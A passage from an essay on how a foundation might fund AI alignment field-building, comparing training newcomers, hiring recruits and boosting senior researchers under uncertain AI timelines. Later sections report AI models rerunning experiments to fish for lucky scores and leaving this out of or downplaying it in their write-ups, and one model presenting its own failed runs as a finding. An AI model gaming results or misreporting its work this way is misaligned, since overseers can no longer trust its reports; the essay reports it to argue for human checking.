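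If 5% of the employees' shares and the match went to technical alignment research over ten years, the field would receive about $350 million a year, or $1.75 million to $5 million for each senior researcher it has now. If funders spent most of it on salaries, they would largely be bidding against one another for the same people.

There may also be too few people to assess the grants. Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving has estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do serious evaluation of AI safety grants. Even so, grantmakers can increase spending quickly. As Coefficient Giving tripled its technical safety team, its grants in the area rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. Hazell thinks the average dollar did about as much good as before. He is judging his own organisation's grants, but his view suggests that worthwhile projects had lacked funding.

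Most of the new donations will still arrive too late to train many people on short timelines, but the foundation can act in December 2026. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens at SecureBio, reasoned a year ago that if a lot of money is about to reach the causes a donor supports, the donor's own money is worth more before the new money arrives. The foundation could therefore pay for more mentor time now, or hire people who can assess grants, so that the field can use later donations better.

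Building large programmes on money that hasn't arrived would be a mistake. Organisations that relied on FTX's promised grants suffered badly when the exchange collapsed. Anthropic earns real revenue, and Kaufman doesn't expect anyone to have to return donations of its shares. But a fall in the share price could still cause the kind of funding slowdown that hurt biomedical science. A fellowship that doubled its intake in 2027 and lost half its funding in 2029 would leave many people partly trained.

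### Saving money for AI researchers

Some funders may prefer to save their money because, if AI systems become good alignment researchers, a dollar could buy far more research in 2029 than in 2026. Funders could pay for thousands of copies at once, none of which would need five years of training.

Whether saving is worthwhile depends on how much cheaper research becomes and how long the opportunity lasts. Let g be the growth of the savings, k the amount of research a dollar buys later compared with now, q the chance that a useful period comes and the funder recognises it, and f the share of the savings that the funder can spend well before it ends. Saving does better only if

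g × k × q × f > 1.

One version of Cook and Corlouer's model includes a "fire alarm", a warning that AGI is a known time away. It assumes the funder can spend 10% of its money during a six-month warning and 20% during a year-long one. Suppose savings grow by 10% and there is an even chance of a useful period. For saving to match spending now, a dollar would have to buy about 18 times as much research later as it does today with six months' warning, or 9 times as much with a year's. A small foundation could probably spend its savings faster than the whole field could. If it could spend 80% in six months, a dollar would need to buy only 2.3 times as much.

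In Cook and Corlouer's results, a six-month warning raised the value of the funder's plan by 36%, and a one-year warning by 56%. To their surprise, the chance to spend at the end made it best to spend faster beforehand. A funder can therefore keep money ready for a late opportunity and still spend more now.

The main danger in waiting is that the period might last only months. Kokotajlo's latest median date for full automation of AI research is only months from his median date for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. That difference shows how brief the gap between the two events could be, though it is not a forecast of the gap. AI will be useful for alignment research before it can automate all of AI research, which lengthens the period, and AI systems already do some alignment work. But a funder who waits for them to become much better may not recognise the right moment until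 most of the period has passed.

Money might not be enough even then. AI companies could reserve their best systems for their own work, and everyone else would want computing power at the same time. Senior researchers would still have to choose the problems and check the answers, particularly if they did not fully trust the AI. A funder who had saved money by cutting back on researchers might then have plenty of AI labour but too few people able to direct it.

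The expected donations from Anthropic are another reason for the foundation not to save much. The company's fund, the employees' pledges and the match total $144 billion. If only 1% of that were available for alignment in 2029, it would be about $1.4 billion, or 48 times the foundation's entire budget. A fall in Anthropic's shares could shrink that sum, and donors may prefer other causes, so a modest reserve is reasonable. But $30 million can do much more for alignment in early 2027, before most of those donors can sell their shares, than it could later.

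## Comparing the three options: a worked calculation

The foundation's trustees can compare their options by estimating how many senior-years of work each would add before transformative AI arrives. Every input below is illustrative because the evidence on lead times and mentor time is too limited to set any of them precisely. The totals therefore matter less than how the options rank and what would change that ranking.

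### If the trustees knew the date

A person in training takes up a mentor's time but also does some useful work. Let k be the net cost, in senior-years per year. If a mentor gives a fifth of her time to a trainee who does a twentieth of a senior researcher's work, k is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. The cost continues for the lead time, L. After that the person produces q senior-years per year until transformative AI arrives at time T. If T is later than L, the total is

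q(T − L) − kL.

The person repays the cost of training if AI arrives later than the break-even time,

T = L + kL/q.

A newcomer with L = 3, k = 0.15 and q = 0.5 breaks even after 3.9 years. Training takes three years and uses 0.45 senior-years, and the newcomer then needs 0.9 years to make up for them. That value of q could describe someone who will do half as much as a typical senior researcher, or someone with an even chance of becoming a typical one. An experienced recruit with L = 0.75 and the same k and q breaks even after about one year.

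Three years is between the fast and typical paths for a newcomer. Nine months is optimistic for a recruit and best fits a machine-learning researcher who has already agreed to move and knows the subject fairly well. Both people have the same k and q, so only the delay differs.

Software managers face the same problem. Fred Brooks wrote in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because existing staff have to stop and train them. The Shape of Code's *How to avoid being a victim of Brooks’ law* (2014) derives the same break-even rule for a programmer who joins before a deadline: the time left after training must exceed the effort spent on training divided by the programmer's later output. It also warns that adding many people at once could halt a project, as everyone waits for someone who is busy teaching. Similarly, k would probably rise if the foundation sent several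 trainees to one small team.

People seem to apply similar reasoning to their own education. *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) studied people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder that shortens life. Those who carried the mutation completed less education and job training than others who had started with the same risk. A 10% shorter life expectancy was associated with roughly 10% less demand for college.

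If the trustees were certain that transformative AI would arrive in exactly three years, the newcomer would finish training on that day and leave the field 0.45 senior-years worse off. The recruit would add 1.01 senior-years. The third option, supporting someone who is already senior with computing or an assistant, for example, would add 0.3 senior-years if it made that researcher 10% more productive from the first day.

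### If the date is uncertain

The simplest way to include uncertainty is to assume that AI is equally likely to arrive in any year if it has not arrived already. Let h be the rate of arrival per year. The chance that AI has not arrived after t years is e^(−ht), and the median wait is 0.693/h. A median of two years means h = 0.347, or a 29% chance of arrival in each year. A median of ten years means h = 0.0693, or about 7% a year.

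To get the expected value, multiply the output at each moment by the chance that AI has not arrived by then, and add up the results. The trainee costs k until L and produces q afterwards, so the sum is

[q·e^(−hL) − k(1 − e^(−hL))]/h.

The term e^(−hL) is the chance that the person finishes training before transformative AI arrives. For the newcomer, it is 35% if the median wait for AI is two years and 81% if it is ten. Dividing by h is the same as multiplying by the average wait, which is 2.9 years in the two-year case and 14.4 in the ten-year case. The 10% boost to an existing senior researcher has no lead time, so its value is 0.1/h.

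| Median arrival | Newcomer | Recruit | 10% boost to a senior | Recruit ÷ newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.23 | 1.01 | 0.29 | 4.4 |
| 3 years | 0.76 | 1.72 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| 5 years | 2.01 | 3.14 | 0.72 | 1.6 |
| 10 years | 5.45 | 6.74 | 1.44 | 1.24 |

*Expected senior-years before transformative AI arrives.*

The recruit is always worth more than the newcomer, because the only difference between them is the recruit's shorter delay, but the ratio falls from 4.4 to 1.24 as the median moves from two years to ten. The boost is worth more than the newcomer if the median is below about 2.2 years, and less if it is above. These values are per person or per grant and don't yet include costs.

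*Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (Lawsen, 2023) uses a simpler version of this calculation. At the time, Metaculus forecasters gave a 41% chance that artificial general intelligence was more than six years away and a 9% chance that it had already arrived. Lawsen divided 41% by the remaining 91% and concluded that a six-year delay would leave a career with 45% of its value, so a doctorate would be worthwhile if it slightly more than doubled the person's impact.

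That shortcut is exact if the yearly chance of AI arriving never changes, because someone who finishes training before AI arrives can then expect as many useful years as someone who starts work today. If the yearly chance rises over time, the person who waited can expect fewer useful years, and the shortcut underestimates the loss from the delay.

### Why uncertainty favours training

Training a newcomer breaks even if transformative AI is known to be 3.9 years away, or if its arrival date is uncertain with a median of only 1.4 years from now. In the uncertain case, there is an 85% chance that AI arrives before the newcomer's work has made up for the training, but the expected gain and loss are still equal.

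This happens because the possible loss is small and the possible gain is large. Taking on a newcomer loses at most 0.45 senior-years, whatever the timing. If transformative AI is ten years away, the gain is 3.05 senior-years, and it grows by half a senior-year for each additional year.

Part of the improvement comes from the longer average wait, since a two-year median goes with an average of 2.9 years. But uncertainty helps the newcomer even when the average stays the same. If AI were certain to arrive in 2.9 years, the newcomer would be worth −0.43 senior-years, compared with +0.23 when the date is uncertain. Uncertainty raises the recruit's value only slightly, from 0.96 to 1.01, because nine months of training will probably finish in time either way. The boost is worth 0.29 in both cases because it adds the same amount every year.

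McConnell made a similar argument against Brooks in *Brooks' Law Repealed?* (McConnell, 1999). He observed that a project that seems three weeks from completion is often six months away, which is long enough for new staff to become useful. Managers who refuse to hire because completion seems close may regret it. McConnell cited a survey in which business software projects overran their schedules by 120% on average.

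His argument depends partly on managers being too optimistic, so that the true date is usually later than the stated one. Forecasts of transformative AI have no such dependable bias, and in 2026 several moved to earlier dates. The case for training newcomers therefore has to rest on the spread of possible dates, and trustees should not assume that AI will be late because software usually is.

### Dividing by the price

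A recruit who is worth 4.4 times as much as a newcomer is better value only if the recruit costs less than 4.4 times as much. With a median of ten years, that limit falls to 1.24 times. For a fair comparison, the trustees need to count costs over the same period as the work, including salaries after training. Those salaries matter even if another employer pays them, because that employer could have hired someone else with the money.

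Suppose a newcomer costs $150,000 a year during training and $300,000 a year afterwards, a recruit costs $300,000 a year throughout, and the boost costs $80,000 a year. Spending stops when transformative AI arrives. The expected cost of each option is the sum of its yearly costs, each multiplied by the expected number of years it applies.

| | Expected cost, 2-year median | Senior-years per $1 million | Expected cost, 10-year median | Senior-years per $1 million |
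|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | $0.59 million | 0.39 | $3.92 million | 1.39 |
| Recruit | $0.87 million | 1.17 | $4.33 million | 1.56 |
| 10% boost | $0.23 million | 1.25 | $1.15 million | 1.25 |

At these prices, the boost is the best purchase if the median forecast for transformative AI is two years away and the worst if it is ten years away. A senior-year from the boost costs $800,000 whenever AI arrives. A senior-year from a newcomer costs about $2.5 million with the two-year median but $720,000 with the ten-year median, because the training cost is spread over more years of work.

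The ranking depends heavily on the price of the boost. With a two-year median, the boost beats the recruit if it costs less than about $85,000 a year, and with a ten-year median, if it costs less than about $64,000. There is also less room to spend money well on the boost than on the other options. The first $80,000 of computing might make a researcher 10% more productive, but the next $80,000 will probably add less, so a foundation with $30 million would soon have to find more researchers to support or turn to the other options.

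### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table repeats the calculation with one change in each row and everything else as before. The units are expected senior-years, without prices.

| Change | Newcomer, 2 years | Recruit, 2 years | Boost, 2 years | Newcomer, 10 years | Recruit, 10 years | Boost, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 1.01 | 0.29 | 5.45 | 6.74 | 1.44 |
| Lead times of 5 years and 21 months | −0.10 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 4.47 | 6.14 | 1.44 |
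| Thinner tail | −0.21 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 3.41 | 4.84 | 1.06 |
| Work loses value at 20% a year | −0.04 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 1.42 | 0.37 |
| Each person trains one newcomer | 0.31 | 1.19 | 0.29 | 9.88 | 11.92 | 1.44 |
| 10% a year leave | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 0.59 |
| Two useful years after arrival | 0.59 | 1.96 | 0.49 | 6.29 | 7.73 | 1.64 |

**A thinner tail.** A constant yearly chance of AI arriving leaves some probability that it arrives very late, and much of a newcomer's expected senior time comes from those cases. With a two-year median, AI has only a 3% chance of taking more than ten years, but that 3% contributes 0.14 of the newcomer's 0.23 expected senior-years.

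If the yearly chance instead rises in proportion to the time that has passed, the newcomer needs a median of 2.9 years to break even, about twice as long as before, and 4.1 years to overtake the boost. This is a case of the Weibull distribution, which can represent a risk that rises, falls or stays constant. Ord has used it to describe how AI agents fail at long tasks.

Published forecasts tend to have thicker tails than the constant-chance model. Ord reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's March forecast had a median of 2030, but the top of its 80% range was later than 2050. A constant yearly chance with the same median would put the top of that range at about 2039. But much of the extra value that a thicker tail appears to add would not be realized, because few people who train now will still be doing alignment research in 2060.

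**Work that matters most just before arrival.** Research can be better when the danger is close enough to understand clearly. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord called the problem of working too far ahead "nearsightedness". He thought specific research done then could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, because it might address the wrong risk or use worse tools. In an interview with Wiblin, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra said she expects a "crunch time" when AI begins to automate AI research, and recommended using the time before it for things that inherently take long to prepare.

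In the extreme case, only the work under way at the moment of arrival counts. If the yearly chance of arrival is a constant h, this multiplies every value by h, so the ranking and the ratios stay the same. With a two-year median, the newcomer adds 0.08 of a senior researcher at that moment, the recruit 0.35 and the boost 0.10. With a ten-year median, the newcomer adds 0.38, the recruit 0.47 and the boost 0.10.

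A later date therefore helps the newcomer less than before, because a long career no longer counts for more than a short one. But if the trustees knew that AI would arrive in exactly ten years, the newcomer and the recruit would be equally valuable, because both would be ready and the recruit's head start would add nothing.

Work can also be worth more if it happens earlier. Benjamin Todd, replying to Lawsen, argued that if the field is still growing by 10 to 20% a year when the danger comes, a year of field-building is worth 10 to 20% more for each year earlier it happens. Some research also has to be done in sequence, so a hundred people working on it for one year achieve much less than ten people working for ten years.

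If work loses value at a continuous rate d, the formula still applies with h + d in place of h. At 20% a year, trustees with a ten-year median should value the options as they would with a 2.6-year median and no loss of value. This lowers the newcomer's ten-year result more than any other change in the table.

A rate that high is hard to defend for all alignment research. Lawsen answered that people working just before transformative AI arrives will know much more about the AI they face, and that research leads may become more useful as more juniors join who need direction. Ord was unsure how many years in advance sequential research needs to start, and noted that business examples seem to involve a couple of years at most. The two effects could roughly cancel for a typical project. For a project that other researchers will build on, the rate might well be 10%, which would make a ten-year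 median equivalent to about four years.

**Trainees who train others.** Suppose each newcomer takes on one trainee as soon as her own training ends, and nobody else would have trained that person. This raises her value by 35% with a two-year median and by 81% with a ten-year median. The recruit also gains from supervising and can start more than two years sooner, so the recruit's advantage hardly changes. Further generations of trainees would add more value, but only if the field has time to train them.

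If 10% of trained people leave each year, and existing senior researchers leave at the same rate, the ten-year values fall by more than half. With a two-year median, the newcomer also loses half her value, while the recruit loses only a quarter, because both take the same resources each year and the newcomer has fewer useful years to make up for them.

The loss could be larger than the formula implies, because each departure also disrupts the people who remain. *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimiliation and Their Impact* (Abdel-Hamid, 1989) simulated software projects in which people left and managers had to hire and train replacements. Turnover raised cost and duration by as much as 40 to 60%. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but departures probably affect small alignment teams in a similar way.

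The basic formula counts only work done before transformative AI arrives. Lawsen considers that too strict, especially if AI could meet the forecasters' definition before it does most research. If human researchers remain fully useful for two years after arrival, the newcomer's value with a two-year median rises from 0.23 to 0.59, which exceeds the boost's value. With a ten-year median, the extra two years make little difference.

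### The trainee's own contribution

The values of k and q depend on the person, and the trustees can learn something about them before committing the money. If a trainee's research makes up for the mentor's time, k is zero and training can never cause a loss. The trainee is then worth 0.51 senior-years with a two-year median. If k is 0.27 or more, perhaps because the mentor spends more than a quarter of her time on someone who produces little, the expected value at that median is zero or negative. The most productive fellows probably have a negative k, meaning they add research from the start, and training them makes sense even if AI arrives first.

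The trustees can also use the formula to work out how good a newcomer has to be. To match the boost with a three-year lead time, a newcomer needs an expected output of 0.56 times a senior researcher's if the median is two years, but only 0.16 times if it is ten. In the discussion under Lawsen's post, Tristan Cook applied the same idea to doctorates, saying that shorter timelines should raise the standard of personal fit that justifies starting one.

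Lawsen thinks personal fit usually matters more than timelines, and the numbers partly support that. The Shape of Code mentions a possible fivefold difference in performance between software developers. If researchers differ as much, an outstanding newcomer could be worth training even if timelines are short, while a weak one might not be worth training even if they are long. But it is hard to tell them apart in advance, since early ratings of junior researchers have been poor predictors.

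### A less favourable case for newcomers

The changes in the table can also occur together. Suppose a newcomer takes five years, the typical estimate (L = 5), and has only a one-in-four chance of becoming a full senior researcher (q = 0.25). The newcomer now breaks even at a median of 3.5 years and overtakes the boost at 7.4 years. The expected value is −0.23 with a two-year median and 1.92 with a ten-year median.

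If the trustees consider those two medians equally plausible, they can average the results. The newcomer is then worth 0.84 senior-years and the boost 0.87, a difference too small to choose between them. With the original, more generous inputs, the newcomer would have been worth 2.84 senior-years, against 0.87 for the boost.

When the options are this close, it matters whether a senior-year does more good if AI comes early or late. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, calls this the leverage of a scenario. In its two estimates, avoiding an AI takeover is 29% and 54% more valuable if AI automates its own research in 2035 rather than 2027. One reason is that a small group seems more likely to seize power if AI develops suddenly and soon. If work in the ten-year case were counted as 30% more valuable, the newcomer would be ahead by 1.13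 to 1.08.

Forethought also finds it plausible that experienced people who can start immediately would reduce takeover risk so much more on short timelines that this would outweigh that difference. If so, work in the two-year case might deserve the extra weight instead. Counting it as 50% more valuable would put the boost ahead, 0.94 to 0.79.

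## How AI research assistants change the delay

A graduate who starts in December 2026 will do most of her training alongside AI systems that write code, run experiments and suggest what to try next. These systems could change the lead time, the time her mentor spends on her and her later output, all of which the comparison so far held fixed.

AI can speed up learning. If a model can explain a method the same evening, a graduate doesn't have to wait a week to ask her mentor, which shortens the lead time L. But AI can also take over the routine work that newcomers used to learn from. The team then needs her less to run experiments, so her work offsets less of the time her mentor spends on her, which raises the net cost k. She also gets less practice, which may lengthen L.

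AI can also raise the output of people who are already senior. This makes a trained researcher more valuable (a higher output q), but each hour a mentor spends teaching takes away more research from the first day. AI might instead replace senior researchers' judgement. If a model chose problems as well as they do, the graduate's later work would add little, however well she had learned.

The table applies each change to the newcomer from the earlier calculation, who takes three years to train, and to the grant that makes an existing senior researcher 10% more productive. The sizes of the changes are guesses.

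| Effect of AI | Changed inputs | Newcomer, 2-year median | Newcomer, 10-year median | Boost, 2-year median | Boost, 10-year median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | L = 3, k = 0.15, q = 0.5 | 0.23 | 5.45 | 0.29 | 1.44 |
| Faster learning | L = 2 | 0.50 | 6.00 | 0.29 | 1.44 |
| Less routine work to learn on | L = 4, k = 0.20 | −0.07 | 4.77 | 0.29 | 1.44 |
| Trained researchers achieve twice as much | q = 1, k = 0.35 | 0.37 | 10.77 | 0.58 | 2.89 |
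| AI may replace senior judgement | 18% chance each year | −0.04 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.37 |

*Expected senior-years before transformative AI arrives, in units of a 2026 senior researcher's output.*

Replacement reduces a newcomer's value by far the most on long timelines, where it removes nine-tenths of it. Trustees could count this risk twice, because some forecasters date transformative AI to when AI can do all AI research, and their median dates already include much of the risk of replacement.

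### What employers expect

The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 already saw AI doing junior work and making senior people more productive. Some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had completely changed in three years, and teams were moving towards AI agents that build whole features on their own. Experienced engineers got far more out of these tools. They noticed when the AI had designed something badly and told it what to fix, while junior engineers often accepted poor code that somebody later had to rewrite. For a small alignment team, that rewriting adds to the work of taking on a trainee.

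The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, or between late 2027 and late 2030. On the typical path, the graduate will be looking for her first job in mid-2028, within that period. Most of the technical organisations also thought that Connectors, who create research agendas, would become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the daily experiments. That would also be a problem for her, because inexperienced Connectors tend to contribute little. John Teichman of MATS commented that AI companies still want Iterators but increasingly look for ones who are part Connector or have exceptional taste.

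When a reader asked how well the employers' 2024 predictions had held up, Teichman said he hadn't checked formally but thought they had got the general direction right. Employers know their own hiring plans much better than they know what AI will be able to do in 2030, so their views about the next two years deserve more weight than their views about the next five.

### Learning with AI help

Several experiments have let some people practise with AI, then tested them without it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, reports one such experiment with 52 programmers, most of them junior. The programmers knew Python but not Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. Those who had an AI assistant finished the exercises about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. They then averaged 50% on a quiz about Trio, compared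 with 67% for those who had worked without AI. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code.

How much programmers learned depended heavily on what they asked the assistant for. Those who left the coding to the assistant learned least, while those who asked for explanations, or questioned the code it gave them, scored about as well as people who had worked without it.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Students who had an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on mathematics practice problems than students who had none, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and did almost no harm to exam scores.

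In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people worked alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who asked for help did worse once the AI was removed, and people asked more often when asking was easy. Because people chose whether to ask, part of the difference may reflect existing differences between those who asked and those who didn't.

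AI help doesn't always harm learning. In an older experiment, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners with a code generator wrote code that was 1.8 times as correct as other beginners' and took little more than half the time. When both groups then worked without it, they did about equally well, even a week later. But the beginners with the generator also had to modify code by hand during the training, which may be why they still learned.

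Records of ordinary practice suggest that the effect depends on the person. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. A style of practice that the study links to AI use was associated with slower improvement, except among users who had made the rosters of two elite contests. This may be because contests without AI select for people who use it to practise more rather than to avoid practising.

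All these studies concern short exercises or programming contests. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that AI companies can see how people use their existing skills, but not whether those people are gaining new ones. As a result, nobody knows how much learning is being lost in ordinary jobs.

Some of the lost skill hardly matters for alignment research. A researcher who can't write Trio code from memory can ask a model to write it. Losing practice at finding errors is more serious, because she will have to judge whether the model's output is correct.

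Research taste might even develop faster. If AI halved the five months it takes to learn whether a problem was a good choice, a researcher would see about sixteen outcomes instead of eight in three and a half years. In the earlier example of two researchers, the better one's chance of a misleadingly poor record would fall from 36% to 23%, and the weaker one's chance of a misleadingly good record from 32% to 19%. A researcher's record would therefore be a somewhat better guide to her judgement, provided she chose the problems and wrote down her predictions before consulting the AI.

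### AI's choice of experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a person or model chooses experiments and interprets the results when the problem is already fixed, which is one part of research taste. It has eight AI research tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The person or model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a separate AI writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports a score. This repeats until the experiments have used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. The same AI does the coding for everyone, so fast programmers have no advantage.

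Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same limits and no AI advice, and the best attempt became the standard. If the expert who made that attempt needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost about $280 each, compared with about $9,100 for the experts' runs. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that.

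If a graduate needs five years to become senior, that rate would mean twenty doublings in that time, or about a millionfold increase, so the trend can't simply continue. The quality of the models' final results relative to the experts' has also grown much more steadily, doubling every 14.6 months since 2023 with no sign of a recent acceleration. The newest models have improved mostly by reaching a good result sooner.

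Jaffe and Sherburn also used a model to label the originality of 540 of the AI submissions. It labelled none as having a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions contained nothing new either, so this doesn't show that people have an advantage. About 92% of the experts' submissions tuned or combined known methods, and 8% modified one.

The experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at recognising noise. The strongest first measured how much the result varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

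TasteVal also gives much clearer feedback than most research does. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four tasks, the multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts could see their scores.

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Project's model, using Daniel Kokotajlo's inputs, and the median date for superintelligent AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that the parts of taste they did not test, including the choice of problems, improve as fast as the parts they did. If those parts do, the graduate has less time before transformative AI, and there is less need for her judgement in that time.

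### Work without a score

In October, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had one attempt at each task, no human help and about as much background information as a new employee, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

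*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its staff. They proposed promising research directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (unrelated to the Astra fellowship) ran a pilot study but gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

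*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models in November, and none met Epoch's standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

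Both sets of results can be true because the tests differ in feedback and in standards. TasteVal gives a score after each experiment, so a weak first idea shows up early enough to be replaced. In Epoch's tasks, the model has to recognize on its own that its first draft is weak. TasteVal compares how quickly a model and an expert reach the same score, so a model can reach it first without producing anything an employer would accept as finished. Epoch judges whether the work is good enough to use. A report that meets 82% of the requirements isn't good enough, because somebody still has to find and fix the rest.

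However, a clear score is not always enough. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI could discover a training method as good as one people had recently invented. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of chip time and a baseline to beat. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gains, after a correction for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none.

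Both models also repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all such work carefully, which reduces the time saved. They compared the models with only one human invention, and it was a good one, so most human researchers might also have failed to match it.

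TASTE (unrelated to TasteVal) comes closest to testing judgement about alignment itself. Anthropic built it from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments. A model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers judged which of each pair was better. Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree with those judgements 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about five points, so the model may have been only slightly better than chance.

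### Fewer trainees, or trainees who check AI?

One funder could read this evidence as a reason to train fewer people, because AI will have a senior researcher's judgement before the trainees do. Another could conclude that trainees should mainly learn to direct and check research done by AI, because there will be much more of it.

The case for training fewer people depends on how fast AI has improved. In June 2023, GPT-4 had a TasteVal multiplier of 0.03. AI went from there to beating the experts in little more than three years, less time than a newcomer typically needs to become senior. If AI improves at choosing problems at the same pace, it will be better at it than the graduate by the time she finishes in December 2031.

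AI models may well improve more slowly at choosing research problems, though. Developers can train them on thousands of tasks that return a score within hours, but the field has only a few alignment agendas to learn from, and researchers still disagree about which were right. Developers could instead train models to match experts' preferences, but those models might inherit the experts' mistakes.

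Much of alignment research, unlike most AI research, asks whether an AI system has the goals its developers intended. If the same system chooses the tests and interprets the results, a fault in its goals could affect both, and the results might look fine. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol only inflated some scores, but anyone who had trusted their write-ups would have been wrong about both methods. Human judgement would therefore still be useful even if a model's were as good.

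Whether the need for human checkers grows depends on how long checking takes. Suppose a senior researcher works 200 eight-hour days a year and spends two days directing and checking each result. She can handle 100 results a year, however many AI can produce, and a second senior researcher would add 100 more. If AI also cut her share of the work to two hours per result, she could handle about 800, and the team might not need a second senior researcher.

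Training people to check AI's work is hard because good checkers need experience. In the MATS interviews, juniors were the ones who accepted bad code, and in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the people who used AI fell furthest behind on finding errors. AI may therefore increase the need for checkers while taking away some of the practice people need to become good at checking.

Some checking is easier to learn. A careful second-year researcher could notice that a model had rerun an experiment until it got a good result by chance, or that a limit was too low for the runs to finish. The graduate could do this from 2028, about three years before she is senior on the typical path, which would make up early for some of the time her mentor spends training her. But models will probably stop making simple mistakes before they stop making subtle ones, so this kind of checking may not be needed for long.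 She would still need most of the usual lead time to learn to judge whether a question is worth asking.

On present evidence, training people to direct and check AI looks worthwhile for at least the next couple of years, since even the best models still need somebody to find their mistakes. The case is weaker for programmes that mostly teach newcomers to run experiments somebody else has designed, because AI already does much of that work and employers expect to hire fewer people for it.

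### What would settle the question

The most direct test would be to have AI and senior researchers each choose alignment problems, and then fund all the projects. A year later, other researchers would judge the results without knowing who had chosen each one. If the AI's projects did at least as well, the case for training fewer people would become much stronger.

Existing benchmarks could give an earlier warning. A model that agreed with experienced researchers on 77% of the TASTE pairs would be about as good a guide to their preferences as another researcher, but that wouldn't show that the model was right where the researchers were wrong. It would be more telling if hiding the scores in TasteVal stopped making a difference, because most alignment research has no such scores.

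Research organisations could also record how many hours their senior staff spend checking each AI result they use, and recheck a random sample for errors. If the hours fell steeply and the error rate did not rise, AI would be replacing part of the judgement that takes longest to train. If the hours per result stayed the same while the number of results grew, organisations would need more people who can check them.

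A fellowship could test whether newcomers can learn to find errors in research. It could randomly assign 60 of its 120 fellows to write down their own plan and predictions before consulting AI, and let the other 60 use AI as they liked. At the end, both groups and some senior researchers would review research reports containing deliberate errors, without using AI. Groups of that size would probably be enough to detect an effect as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found. If fellows from either group caught nearly as many errors as the senior researchers, training could relieve the shortage of checkers within a year or two. If the fellows missed most of the errors, new trainees would reduce that shortage only after several more years of experience.

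## Planning when the arrival date is uncertain

The foundation's trustees have to make their first grants before anyone can run those tests, and a plan that suits one arrival date may waste most of the money if transformative AI arrives at a different time. Some researchers would advise them to plan mainly for an early date, even if a late one is more likely.

### The case for favouring early dates

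Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, gives several reasons to plan for AI arriving soon. If it does, few people will have had time to help, so each person's contribution matters more. Early arrival is also easier to prepare for, because the leading companies and methods will probably be today's. And people who prepare for an early date can switch to longer plans if AI turns out to be slow, but those who start with long plans can't get the first years back.

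Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, put a number on the first reason. He compared a little extra work aimed at an early arrival (S, for soon) with the same amount aimed at a late one (L):

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

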